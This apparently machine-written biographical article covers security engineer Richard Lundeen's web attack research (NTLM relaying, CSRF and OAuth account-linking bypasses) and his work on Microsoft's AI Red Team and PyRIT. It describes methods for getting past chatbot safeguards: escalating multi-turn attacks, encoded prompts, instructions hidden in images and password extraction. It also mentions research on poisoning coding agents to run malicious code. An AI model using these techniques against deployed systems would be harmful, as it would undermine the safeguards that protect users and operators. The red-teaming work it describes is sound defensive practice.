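# Richard Lundeen: from web application security to Microsoft's AI Red Team

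## Who is Richard Lundeen, and what is known of his career?

Richard Lundeen, who often signs as Rich, is a security engineer at Microsoft. He works on the company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own AI models and products to find out how they fail. He also maintains PyRIT (the Python Risk Identification Tool), the open-source software the group uses to automate these tests. More than a decade earlier, a Microsoft security engineer of the same name gave conference talks on how to break into web applications. The two are very probably the same person, though no known public page explicitly confirms this.

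Lundeen is of interest mainly for his work on PyRIT, which Microsoft (2024) released publicly on 22 February 2024 so that people outside the company could also use it to test generative AI. In a snapshot of the project's history on Ecosyste.ms, a site that gathers statistics on open-source software, an account called "rlundeen2" has 164 of 608 commits (recorded changes to the code), the most of any of the 75 contributors. Roman Lutz is second with 100. Commit counts are a crude measure because commits range from trivial fixes to major rewrites, but a lead of that size suggests that the account's owner was central to the work.

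Public information about Richard Lundeen's career is limited to conference programmes, a set of slides, author lists and a few lines of biography.

Lundeen first specialised in application security, which involves finding and fixing weaknesses in software. He worked mostly on websites and the frameworks used to build them. Such a weakness often causes no crash or visible error. The site works properly for honest users, but an unexpected request can make it do something its programmers never intended. *New Ways I'm Going to Hack Your Web App* (Ou and Rich, 2011), a conference talk he gave with Jesse Ou, took its examples from Facebook, WordPress and Microsoft's Office 365 and Exchange, all of which had decent defences that did not cover every case.

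A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Microsoft describes the practice as imitating real adversaries, including their tools and procedures, to uncover blind spots and check assumptions. Checking assumptions matters because people tend to trust the defences they have built.

AI red teaming carries this over to systems such as chatbots. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes it as probing both the safety and the security of generative AI. The security work is close to the older trade, because it tests whether an outsider can reach data or trigger an action that should be off limits. The safety work is less familiar to a web security specialist, because a system can do harm through what it writes even if nobody has broken into it. Ray's *Red teams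 think like hackers to help keep AI safe* gives the examples of biased or inaccurate results and new ways for ill-intentioned people to stir up discord. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, about four years before ChatGPT appeared. Bullwinkel and colleagues have tested more than 100 products, but they still call the field nascent and see many open questions about how to run such an operation.

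### Education and first jobs

Almost everything known about Lundeen's education and early employment comes from three sentences on his speaker page for the 28th Chaos Communication Congress, the annual gathering of the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club. He and Ou spoke there on the evening of 29 December 2011.

According to that page, he held a master's degree in computer science from the University of Idaho. He had worked as a security consultant for IOActive, a firm that other companies hire to test their security, and had then moved to Microsoft as a security engineer. His work there included security research, tool development, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to see how far an attacker could get) and code review (reading source code for flaws).

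The biography contains no dates and does not name a thesis. It places IOActive before Microsoft, but does not show when he earned his degree. The natural guess is that he earned it before he began consulting, but the biography does not confirm this. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so the basic facts are probably sound.

### An early tool

The "tool development" on that page includes at least one public tool. In 2012 Lundeen wrote a module for Metasploit, an open-source framework that penetration testers use to run attacks. Rapid7, the company behind Metasploit, lists the module in its database as *HTTP Client MS Credential Relayer* (2018), with Lundeen as the only listed author.

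The module attacks NTLM, a protocol that Windows machines use to log in to one another. In NTLM the server sends the client a random challenge, and the client answers with a value computed from that challenge and the user's password. The password itself never crosses the network. The weakness is that, without further protections, the answer does not bind the client to one particular server. An attacker can therefore stand between two machines:

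1. The victim's browser loads an address on the attacker's server, which asks for an NTLM login.
2. The attacker opens a connection to the machine he really wants and receives its challenge.
3. He passes that challenge to the victim, whose computer answers it.
4. He hands the answer to the target machine, which now treats him as the victim.

*Generic Metasploit NTLM Relayer*, a 2012 talk at the Black Hat USA security conference, covers an attack that works without the attacker ever learning the password. Its abstract lists reasons defenders gave for thinking they were safe: that the newer version of the protocol was immune, that a 2008 patch had closed the hole, and that the victim had to be an administrator. The speaker, who describes the Metasploit module as his own work, thought all of these were mistaken and wanted a working tool to prove it.

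Relaying was already a known attack, and Lundeen's module widened what it could do. The module could pass a login on to websites or to SMB, the protocol Windows uses for file sharing. On a file server, it could list folders, write and delete files, and run programs. It could also chain requests, using data from one response in the next request. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. Many websites defend against this by putting a secret token in each form. Lundeen's module could fetch a page as the victim, extract the token and submit the form with it.

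An outside tester tried the module early. malicious.link's *Cross-Protocol Chained Pass the Hash for Metasploit* (2012), a blog post of 10 July, calls it "pretty epic" and reproduces the log of a trial on two machines. After the victim loaded a single web address, the module wrote a file called secret.txt to the second machine, read back its 13 bytes, listed the shared folders, deleted the file and began starting a new service, the step that leads to running code of the attacker's choice. The blogger had not yet tested whether several targets would work at once. One enthusiastic post doesn't show how widely people used the module, but the log is direct evidence that it did what its author had promised.

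The module's proposed code existed by July 2012, when the blog post linked to it. Rapid7's entry gives 30 May 2018 as its creation date, but this is most likely when Rapid7 added the entry to its database. In the conference abstract, Lundeen said he hoped to get the module into the official version of Metasploit before his talk. It was added, but it is unclear when.

### The gap after 2013

Lundeen next appeared at Black Hat Europe, which InfoconDB, a catalogue of security conferences, places in Amsterdam from 12 to 15 March 2013. He spoke about the barriers browsers put between websites. The Black Hat archive lists his name and an abstract but no biography. In his slides, *The Deputies Are Still Confused*, he introduces himself by his first name, a Twitter handle and a website, both called "webstersprodigy", and mentions no employer. Some of his examples involve Microsoft products, which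 is consistent with his being a Microsoft engineer, but many other people in web security could have used the same examples.

After Amsterdam, there is no dated public record of his work for almost eleven years. The next is Microsoft's announcement of PyRIT's release on 22 February 2024, which lists Richard Lundeen among the engineering contributors. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), a paper from October of that year, describes the tool and its purpose, and lists Richard Lundeen of Microsoft fourth among its twenty authors. No dated source from between December 2011 and February 2024 identifies his employer. The simplest reading is that he stayed at Microsoft throughout, since he was there at both ends of the gap, but he may also have left and come back.

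It is not known when Lundeen turned to AI either, and he has not publicly explained why he did. He must have been working on PyRIT before its release in February 2024, and his place near the front of the paper's long author list suggests more than a passing contribution. He could have belonged to the AI Red Team from its founding in 2018, joined after generative AI had multiplied its work, or come to it through PyRIT itself.

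Records of his career are more frequent from then on. He co-wrote the January 2025 study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which has 26 authors, and in the same month he wrote a short post for PyRIT's website. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification*, a commercial course that includes a 58-minute session by him, lists him as Principal Software Engineering Lead for Microsoft's AI Red Team. The course page is undated, but it advertises a paper from October 2025, so its current text is no older than that. The page doesn't mention his earlier career.

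### One person or two?

A biography covering both the web security years and the AI years would settle whether the same Lundeen did both kinds of work. Without one, the case that he did rests on details scattered across several sources.

| Date | Source | Name | Employer | Other identifying detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Chaos Communication Congress | Rich Lundeen | Microsoft | Idaho degree, IOActive |
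| July 2012 | malicious.link | None | None | "webstersprodigy" accounts on Twitter and GitHub |
| Module from 2012 | Lundeen, Metasploit entry | Rich Lundeen | None | Same contact address as the 2013 slides |
| March 2013 | Lundeen, Amsterdam slides | Rich Lundeen | None | "webstersprodigy"; contact line has "Richard" |
| February 2024 | Microsoft, PyRIT announcement | Richard Lundeen | Microsoft | Listed among PyRIT's engineers |
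| October 2024 | Lopez Munoz and colleagues | Richard Lundeen | Microsoft | Co-author of the PyRIT paper |
| January 2025 | Lundeen (2025), in *Using PyRIT as a Bug Hunter* | Rich Lundeen | None | Post on PyRIT's website |
| October 2025 or later | Learn Prompting | Richard Lundeen | Microsoft | Maintainer of PyRIT |

The early entries seem to describe the same person. The handle and the contact address tie the Metasploit module to the Amsterdam slides. The 2011 and 2013 speakers have the same name, and both talks were billed as showing ways around the usual protections against cross-site request forgery and clickjacking, a trick that gets users to click on something they cannot see. It is unlikely that two people of that name gave such similar talks fifteen months apart.

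The later entries are also consistent with one another, since all of them concern PyRIT. The link between the two groups is weaker, because no entry from 2024 onwards mentions Idaho, IOActive or "webstersprodigy", and none from before 2014 mentions AI. The Metasploit code also came from the GitHub account "webstersprodigy", while the PyRIT commits belong to "rlundeen2". This difference is weak evidence against a match, because engineers often keep a separate account for work or change their handle.

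The surname is uncommon, and both the web security speaker and the engineer in the PyRIT paper worked in security at Microsoft and specialised in attacking systems in order to improve them. The PyRIT paper lists the engineer as Richard, but he signed his post of 14 January 2025 as Rich. The speaker also went by Rich, and the contact line in his Amsterdam slides shows that his name was Richard. A company of Microsoft's size could have employed two security engineers called Richard Lundeen who both went by Rich, but it is much more likely that one engineer changed his subject.

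## What did he find in web application security?

Lundeen's findings on web security come mainly from his 2011 talk with Jesse Ou and his own 2013 talk. In the 2013 talk, he explains most clearly why decent defences failed. Many of them relied on a cookie, which an attacker can often replace even if he cannot read it.

### Cookies and the confused deputy

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. The browser sends it back with every later request to that site, so the site can recognise the visitor from page to page. After a login, the cookie usually holds a session ID, which identifies the logged-in user. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) describes this ID as a stand-in for the user's credentials, which is why attackers want it.

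Browsers therefore have to keep websites apart. Under the same-origin policy, one website should not normally be able to read or change another's content, even if both are open in neighbouring tabs. Lundeen called this the "simple answer", because the policy has many quirks. For instance, any page can make the browser send a request to any other site. The page can't read the reply, but browsers traditionally attached the other site's cookies to the request.

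Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits this quirk. For example, a customer who is logged in to a bank opens a malicious page, and the page makes the browser send the bank a payment order, which arrives with a valid session cookie. Large sites were open to such attacks. *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Zeller and Felten, 2008) described a vulnerability at the New York Times, which the newspaper then fixed.

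The title of Lundeen's 2013 talk, *The Deputies Are Still Confused*, alludes to a much older incident. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how it happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file for the output, the compiler overwrote the records.

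Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed passing a program the permission to use a file together with the reference to it. Hamiel and Moyer (2009), in *Dynamic Cross-Site Request Forgery*, treat CSRF as the same problem under a newer name, which Pete Watkins coined in 2001. In CSRF, the browser is the deputy because it carries out a malicious page's instructions with the user's authority.

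The usual defence is the secret form token that Lundeen's Metasploit module could extract. The site requires this token with each submission. A malicious page can trigger a request but can't read the token, so the forged request fails. Thomas Schreiber recommended this defence in 2004, with the secret stored in the user's session on the server. It was standard practice by 2009, but Hamiel and Moyer noted that many sites did not tie the token to a particular session. Lundeen later showed the problems this could cause.

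### The 2011 talk

Ou and Rich argued that even developers who get security "basically right" leave edge cases that an attacker can use. They blamed this partly on the age of the web. Developers have to keep up with new attack techniques while old problems keep returning. Browsers also combine rules from the 1990s with the features of HTML5, then the newest version of the language used to write web pages.

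Their examples included Facebook, WordPress, Office 365, Exchange and Live, another Microsoft product. They promised ways around CSRF and clickjacking protections, attacks through XML, a common data format, that let the attacker run commands on the server, and advice on defending against all of these. The abstract doesn't match flaws to products, so it doesn't show how badly any of the five was affected.

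Another item on their list was "non-exploitable" cross-site scripting (XSS). In XSS, an attacker gets his own script to run inside another site's pages. Some XSS flaws look harmless because the script runs only for someone logged in as the attacker. Ou and Lundeen argued that attackers could still exploit these flaws, and Lundeen's 2013 slides show how.

### Writing a cookie without reading it

Black Hat's abstract for the 2013 talk advertised ways to bypass protections that even "top notch people/organizations" recommended. Lundeen started from the idea that writing another site's cookies is often much easier than reading them. His slides illustrate this with an imaginary bank.

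The bank has its public relations pages at pr.bank.com and its customer accounts at secure.bank.com. A browser lets either site set a cookie for all of bank.com, and then sends that cookie to both. It sends only the cookie's name and value, so the request doesn't show which site set it. If two cookies have the same name, most web frameworks (ready-made code on which developers build sites) use the first. An attacker who can run a script on the public relations pages, which the bank may guard less carefully, can therefore influence the cookies that the accounts site receives. Lundeen listed two other ways to write cookies: interfering with the victim's network connection, and finding a page that copies part of a request into a cookie.

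This defeats double submit, a popular form of the token defence. The site puts the same random value in a cookie and in the form, and accepts the request if the two match. This is convenient because the server doesn't have to store the value. But an attacker who can write the cookie can choose both values.

Tying the token to the user's session is safer, and Microsoft's .NET MVC framework did this. Lundeen called its protection "very good". It checked that the token matched the cookie, belonged to the right user and had not expired, and that the user was properly logged in. However, it took the user's identity from the framework's default session. If the bank's developers added their own login system, a different cookie would identify the customer, but the framework would still check tokens against the default session. An attacker could then supply a default session and a matching token,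 and every check would succeed even though the customer was logged in as someone else.

Lundeen demonstrated this on .NET MVC, but said that most languages and frameworks tied their protection to the default session in the same way. Single sign-on, where one login gives access to many services, has a similar problem because systems such as Kerberos identify the user without cookies, while the framework's built-in CSRF protection depends on them.

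He recommends that a site like the bank allow changes only through POST requests, the kind browsers use to submit forms, and require an unguessable token with each one. The token should be cryptographically tied to the session ID, and the session ID to the login. An attacker who plants a session and token from pr.bank.com then can't use them against the customer's account, because they belong to the attacker's own login.

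Lundeen advised testers to look for the weakness by checking whether a site would accept one user's values in another user's session. He warned that a successful test did not guarantee a working attack, because the attacker still needed a way to write the cookie.

That condition was easy to meet on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents and team sites. Each customer had a separate address under sharepoint.com and could run scripts there by design, so a hostile customer could set cookies that browsers would also send to other customers' sites. By controlling which cookies the victim's browser sent to a page with a "non-exploitable" XSS flaw, the attacker could run a script in that browser under the address of the victim's own SharePoint site. Lundeen said he had picked SharePoint as a good, easy example and that the problem could arise elsewhere.

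The slides cover clickjacking only briefly, with a module for the browser attack tool BeEF and some edge cases in X-Frame-Options, the setting that lets a site stop other sites from displaying it inside their pages. Lundeen left the details of clickjacking and NTLM relaying to a white paper.

### Attaching an account to someone else's

The most far-reaching part of the 2013 talk was about buttons such as "log in with Facebook". Many of them use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one site rely on an account held at another. The site sends the user's browser to an identity provider such as Facebook, the user logs in there, and the provider sends the browser back with a code that lets the site confirm who the user is. Many sites also let users link an outside account to their existing one, so that they can log in to the site with either.

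Lundeen considered what happens if the outside account belongs to an attacker. In his example, the victim is logged in to the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, but the victim's browser is logged in to Facebook as the attacker. If a forged request makes Stack Overflow link the two accounts, the attacker can use his own Facebook login to enter the victim's Stack Overflow account without the victim's password.

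The attack builds on login CSRF, in which an attacker secretly logs a victim in to the attacker's account on an honest site. Stanford Web Security Research's *Cross-Site Request Forgery* had already introduced that variant and found that its severity depended on the site. Account linking lets an attacker use login CSRF to take over the account the victim cares about, even though the forged login seems fairly harmless by itself because the attacker's account contains nothing of the victim's.

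The damage could also last because, according to Lundeen, users often could not remove a linked login, and on some sites the new login could remove the old one. One vulnerable provider was enough to expose a site with several login buttons. This made a provider's minor flaws more serious. Lundeen thought that an XSS flaw in FeedBurner, a Google service for web feeds, would probably do little harm to Google accounts but could matter a great deal to other sites that trusted google.com to identify their users.

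OAuth already had a defence, a value called "state". The site creates it before sending the user to the provider, then checks that the provider's response contains the same value. This works only if outsiders can't guess the value and the site has tied it to the session of the browser that began the login. Lundeen reported that "not one application I looked at did this", and that his linking attack worked on every application he tested. The slides show Stack Exchange (the network to which Stack Overflow belongs), Woot and IMDb, but don't include the sample size or how he chose the sites. His result shows that the mistake was easy to find on well-known sites, but not how common it was across the web.

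Other evidence from those years suggests that he was not just lucky in his choice. In *Re: Auth Code Swap Attack* (2011), an exchange on the OAuth group's mailing list, Torsten Lodderstedt wanted to require sites to prevent CSRF, while another participant preferred to strongly recommend a solution without requiring the "state" parameter. Eight months after Lundeen's talk, a security advisory, *RubyGem omniauth-facebook CSRF vulnerability* (josef, 2013), covered a library that added Facebook logins to websites. Versions up to 1.4.0 had no CSRF protection, and the protection in version 1.4.1 was flawed.

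Lundeen asked whether the sites or the providers were responsible for the bug, and saw possible fixes for both. Sites could tie the "state" parameter to the session. Providers could protect their own login forms against CSRF, or perhaps separate logging in from linking an account.

### What has changed since 2013

Sites can now defend against ordinary CSRF by giving a cookie the SameSite setting, which makes the browser leave the cookie out of requests that other sites trigger. In 2020 Chrome began applying a moderate version of this rule to cookies without the setting, so many sites gained some protection without changing anything.

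SameSite protects Lundeen's bank much less, because browsers generally treat pr.bank.com and secure.bank.com as the same site. Starting a cookie's name with "__Host-" helps more. Browsers accept such a cookie only over an encrypted connection and return it only to the exact address that set it. Another subdomain therefore can't plant one for secure.bank.com, but the bank's developers have to opt in by using the prefix.

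Ten years after the Amsterdam talk, attacks that replace cookies still worked against widely used software. In *Cookie Crumbles* (2023), Squarcina, Adão and colleagues studied how attackers can interfere with web sessions. Squarcina's slides list 9 of 13 web frameworks as vulnerable, including Express, Flask and Symfony. The work produced 30 vulnerability disclosures and contributed to changes in the cookie standard, according to the talk abstract in Thinkst's *Cookie Crumbles* entry.

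Lundeen's point about developers unknowingly disabling a framework's protection has also held up. *Where We Stand (or Fall)*, a 2021 study of CSRF defences, identified 157 security risks in 37 frameworks, 17 of them directly exploitable. More than a third of the frameworks required developers to write code, change a setting or find an outside library to get any CSRF defence. Framework makers disagreed with one another about who was responsible for dealing with many of the risks.

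The rules for OAuth are now stricter. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) requires sites to prevent CSRF. A site can use a one-time "state" token bound to the user's browser, or a newer mechanism called PKCE. With PKCE, the site creates a fresh secret for each login, sends the provider a value derived from it, and must later present the secret itself. That secret won't match a code from a login that an attacker began elsewhere.

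The guidance also moves some responsibility to the provider. The IETF, the standards body that published it, notes that many sites still do not use or check "state" properly, so it requires the provider's server to block a related attack.

These OAuth rules would not by themselves stop the attack Lundeen described on Stack Overflow. They define CSRF as a forged answer that reaches the site without coming from the provider. In Lundeen's example, the forged request starts the linking in the victim's own browser, so the provider's answer is genuine and both the "state" and PKCE checks pass. The site also has to protect the request that starts the linking, using the same kind of session-bound token Lundeen recommended for the bank.

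## What is his role on the AI Red Team, and with whom does he work?

Lundeen's work on PyRIT is well documented, but his exact title on the AI Red Team is less certain. Learn Prompting's course page lists him as Principal Software Engineering Lead, but no known Microsoft biography or staff page confirms this.

### How the team is organised

When Microsoft set up the team in 2018, its members mainly looked for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models, for instance by altering an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the work grew because AI systems became more capable and Microsoft began to build them into many more products.

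Other groups at the company were studying the harm generative AI could cause. According to Microsoft, these groups and the security testers decided they would be stronger together. The combined team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. Microsoft describes it as one of the industry's first red teams to cover both security and "responsible AI", which includes harms such as bias.

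The team has three parts: operations, tool development and research. In Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a podcast interview recorded in August 2025, Tori Westerhoff called operations, the group she leads, one of three "pillars". Her staff attack models, features and whole products from across Microsoft before release. They look for conventional security flaws and test whether a system would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or could act on its own in dangerous ways.

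The tool developers automate the tedious parts of that work. Much of the work is repetitive because generative AI is probabilistic. Microsoft points out that the same input can produce different outputs, so a prompt that fails once may succeed later. Before PyRIT, testers might have to copy prompts from a spreadsheet and send them by hand.

The two groups depend on each other. When Westerhoff's testers find a trick that works reliably, the developers can add it to PyRIT. The testers can then try it on the next product with thousands of prompts and use the results to decide where a person should look more closely. Westerhoff said this also spares her staff from reading huge numbers of disturbing responses.

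### What Lundeen does there

The best evidence of Lundeen's own work is PyRIT's development history. In the snapshot on Ecosyste.ms, the account "rlundeen2", which is very probably his, had opened 256 of the project's 1,193 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Roman Lutz was again second, with 164. Lutz had also opened 79 issues, which are bug reports and suggested improvements, while "rlundeen2" had opened 12. Lundeen therefore seems to have spent more of his visible effort on changing the code than on reporting bugs or suggesting improvements.

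These numbers are consistent with the title on the course page but can't confirm it, because a senior engineer who manages nobody could write as much code, and a manager could write much less. The numbers also reflect little of whatever work he does inside Microsoft that isn't public.

His latest known code contribution, from about July 2025, was a fix to how one type of attack handled scores, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Azure/PyRIT issues and pull requests*. The course page, which is a few months newer, is the most recent evidence that he belongs to the team. He likely still does, but no known source from 2026 confirms it.

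### His colleagues

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar heads the team. CRN's *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable* identified him as its head in January 2025, as did Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* in the summer of 2026. On Microsoft's blog he goes by "Data Cowboy". He co-wrote both of the team's papers that list Lundeen as an author. He is also presumably the "Ram" who joined Lundeen and a colleague named Martin for a December 2024 talk about Zero Day Quest, a Microsoft bug-hunting event.

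Pete Bryan, another co-author of both papers, is also described as leading the AI Red Team in his 2024 biography for BruCON, a Belgian security conference. Either the leadership changed around the end of that year or Bryan led part of the team under Siva Kumar. Bryan had previously run a group at Microsoft that wrote software to detect known attackers. His current post is unclear.

Gary Lopez, who appears in the papers as Gary D. Lopez Munoz, created PyRIT and is the first author of the paper describing it. He has since left Microsoft.

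Lutz is probably the colleague whose daily work is closest to Lundeen's. PyData's *Roman Lutz* (2025), a speaker page for a November conference, describes him as a Responsible AI Engineer on the team and a maintainer of PyRIT. Lundeen came from security, but Lutz trained as a software engineer and became interested in responsible AI at hackathons about bias in machine learning.

Amanda Minnich is the second author of both papers. Her Microsoft speaker page, from no later than March 2025, describes her as the manager of Long-Term Ops and Research, a group within the AI Red Team that develops new attack methods. Westerhoff, also a co-author of both papers, has a background in neuroscience and national security.

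### Lessons from 100 products

The team's fullest public account of its work is the January 2025 study by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Lundeen is nineteenth in its author list, which includes 18 of the 20 people who wrote the PyRIT paper. The authors present their conclusions jointly, so readers cannot pick out his own opinions.

The study draws on more than 80 operations, which had covered more than 100 products by October 2024. In the PyRIT paper, written that same month, Lopez Munoz and colleagues reported that more than 100 operations had used PyRIT. The figures conflict, most likely because the PyRIT paper counted products instead of operations.

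Bullwinkel and colleagues offer eight lessons and five case studies. They chose the cases themselves and do not report how often their attacks succeeded across all the products. Their study is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong with an AI product, but weak evidence of how common each problem is.

For each finding, they describe who caused the problem, what that person did, which weakness made it possible and what harm followed. The person need not be an attacker. In one case, the team examined how a chatbot responded to users in distress, who might come to harm without trying to break anything.

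Their first lesson is to start from what a system can do and where people will use it. A mistake that hardly matters in a creative writing tool could be dangerous in one that summarises medical records. They also found that attackers rarely need sophisticated mathematics. A researcher with full access to a model can compute gradients, which show how to change an input to push the model towards a wrong answer, but simple methods often work just as well. For example, the team got past the safeguards of a model that handles both text and images by placing instructions inside an image.

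The authors distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. Benchmark scores are easy to compare because every model gets the same tests, but those tests cover only harms their designers had already thought of. A red team can look for new harms, but its findings are harder to turn into a measurement. The authors acknowledge that responsible AI harms are widespread and difficult to measure.

They aim to use repeated rounds of testing and repair to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it, but they do not expect anyone to finish securing AI. In *On Generative AI Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) listed all eight lessons but did not assess the evidence for them. He thought they were more useful than the three "takeaways" in Microsoft's blog post about the study.

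### What automation can't do

The lessons on automation are the most relevant to Lundeen's work. The authors recommend tools such as PyRIT because they let a team cover many more risks than it could by hand. They also think people must stay involved to decide which risks matter most and to recognise kinds of harm that no one has described before.

The results are also difficult to judge. According to Microsoft, a language model can detect hate speech or explicit sexual content in a response, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. Developers had trained and tested most models mainly in English, so testers also needed people who understood other languages and cultures. Microsoft thought that only humans could fully assess how a chatbot responds to someone in distress.

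Lutz similarly said in the August 2025 interview that an automatic judge that is right 80% of the time is of little use, because someone still has to check every result by hand. PyRIT therefore lets a person edit an attack before it goes out or decide whether it worked.

Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so the doubts about their specialist knowledge are probably the most outdated. The need for someone to decide what counts as harm is less likely to disappear, because that decision depends partly on values.

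### An old web flaw in an AI product

One of the five cases would have been familiar to any web security specialist. The team found that an AI video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program. The old version left the application open to server-side request forgery (SSRF).

SSRF resembles the cross-site request forgery that Lundeen described in 2013, except that the attacker misuses a server instead of a victim's browser. It works like this:

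1. The attacker prepares a malicious video file and uploads it to the application.
2. While processing the file, FFmpeg sends a request to an address the attacker has chosen.
3. The request comes from the company's own server, so it may reach internal systems that are closed to outsiders.

The attacker might then gain more privileges inside the system. The developers' fix was also conventional. They updated FFmpeg and ran it in an isolated environment without network access.

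The attack does not involve the AI model, so a team that tested only the model's answers would have missed the flaw. The case supports the paper's argument that AI products have the weaknesses of ordinary software as well as new ones. It also suggests why a team like this would want people with Lundeen's earlier experience, though there is no evidence that he worked on this case.

### The team in 2026

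Microsoft has since begun to bring in more outside help. On 27 July 2026, Siva Kumar (2026) announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. He argued that no single company has all the technical, linguistic and regional knowledge that testing now requires. This extends the 2025 study's point about human expertise to experts who may not work for Microsoft.

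EXTRA has two parts. The first consists of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Some of the labs study how people could attack or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. The second is a network of specialists who can join the team's tests when the team lacks expertise in a particular language, region or type of attack.

The gifts are small and unrestricted, and Microsoft says it doesn't want to steer the research towards its own products. NYU (2026) reported that its Alignment Research Group had received $25,000. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received the same amount for Tseng's work. If all 18 labs got that much, the total would be $450,000, which could pay for some useful projects but would not support many full-time researchers for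 long.

The announcement thanks 16 people by name, including Minnich and five other co-authors of the 2025 study. Lundeen is not among them, but neither are Lutz, Westerhoff and Bryan, so his absence is weak evidence about his position.

The team's research now also covers coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. Developers often build these agents by further training an existing model, using datasets or saved copies of models from someone else. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker who tampers with either could make the finished agent run malicious code. The team worked with Microsoft's Defender researchers on the project, which Microsoft published on 12 November 2026.

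It covers an area that the team had previously left mostly to others. In August 2025, Westerhoff said that supply chain attacks, which corrupt the components a product is built from, were a little outside her team's scope because the team focused on testing products before release.

Lundeen is not among the five people bylined on the November article, though three of them, Minnich, Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi, were his co-authors on the 2025 study. There is no particular reason to expect his name there, since the article is attack research and nearly all his known work for the team has been on its tools.

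## What has he contributed to automating AI red teaming?

Gary Lopez created PyRIT, and Lundeen did much of the work to make it a consistent tool. Most of his documented contributions are to parts that nearly every test uses: the connections to AI systems, the stored records, the scoring and the common way of running an attack.

### From scripts to a public tool

In 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool that automated attacks on older machine-learning systems. It did not suit generative AI, so the AI Red Team wrote one-off scripts when it began testing generative systems in 2022. According to Microsoft, the team added features as it encountered new kinds of systems and risks, and the scripts grew into PyRIT.

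In its announcement, Microsoft acknowledged other work on the same problem, including PAIR, an academic method in which one language model writes and refines attacks on another, and garak, an open-source testing tool. PyRIT's developers built it from separate parts so that they could add new attacks and new types of AI system without rewriting the rest.

Microsoft's main evidence for PyRIT was a test of one of its Copilot assistants. The team chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies within hours, which the company said would otherwise have taken weeks. Microsoft didn't say how many of the prompts exposed a real problem or how often the scores were right.

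The announcement lists Lundeen first of four people under "Engineering". The list isn't alphabetical, so the order may reflect how much each person contributed, though Microsoft doesn't explain it.

### How a test works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot will reveal a password it has instructions to keep secret. She gives PyRIT that objective, names the chatbot as the target, and picks a second language model to play the attacker. The test then runs like this:

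1. The attacking model reads the objective and writes a message.
2. PyRIT can change the message's form, for instance by translating or encoding it, to check whether the target's safeguards still recognise the request. The parts that do this are "converters".
3. PyRIT sends the message to the target and stores the exchange in a database, which the project calls "memory".
4. A scorer, often another language model, judges whether the reply meets the objective.
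5. If it doesn't, the attacking model uses the reply and the scorer's feedback to write its next message.

The test stops when the scorer reports success or the conversation reaches the limit set by the tester. The tester can then read the stored exchange and decide whether the scorer's result is correct.

This is a multi-turn test. PyRIT can also run single-turn tests, in which it sends prepared prompts and scores each reply separately. These are faster, but they don't adapt after a refusal, as a real attacker usually would. Running either kind of test many times helps a team estimate how likely a failure is, which Bullwinkel and colleagues give as one reason to automate.

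### The 2024 paper

The October 2024 paper on PyRIT describes six main components, one more than the February announcement listed. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report the tool's use in more than 100 operations and include a proof of concept and a case study.

The proof of concept uses Gandalf, a public game from the security company Lakera in which the player tries to get a chatbot to reveal a password. The chatbot's defences become stronger at each level, and the demonstration covers levels 1 to 4. Gandalf is a convenient test because the password is either right or wrong, so it is easy to tell whether an attack worked. Most of the harms that the AI Red Team looks for are harder to judge.

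The case study, on Microsoft's Phi-3 family of small language models, is closer to the team's ordinary work than the other example, but neither is a controlled comparison between PyRIT and unaided testers. The team's continued use of PyRIT is better evidence that it is useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who include many of the same people, say PyRIT moved their operations from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation.

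### Making attacks interchangeable

By August 2024 different contributors had written several multi-turn attacks for PyRIT, drawing partly on published research. These included PAIR; Crescendo, which begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually; and TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), which explores several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. A fourth, more general attack followed whatever strategy the tester described.

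All four needed an attacking model, a target, a scorer and an objective, but Lundeen (2024) explained in a post of 3 December that they differed in their names, inputs and outputs. Even the limit on a conversation's length had two names, and testers had to supply it at different points in the code. He also questioned the term "attack_strategy", which the general attack used for its goal.

His post describes a common interface, a fixed set of inputs and outputs that all four attacks now shared:

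| Purpose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What the test should achieve | `attack_strategy` in the general attack | `objective` |
| Limit on the conversation | `max_conversation_depth` in PAIR, `max_rounds` in Crescendo | `max_turns` |
| AI system under test | `prompt_target` | `objective_target` |
| Model that writes the prompts | `red_teaming_chat` | `adversarial_chat` |
| Result | A score from Crescendo, usually a conversation from the others | One type of result with the conversation and the outcome |
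| Displaying the conversation | `print_conversation` or `print` | `print_conversation_async` |

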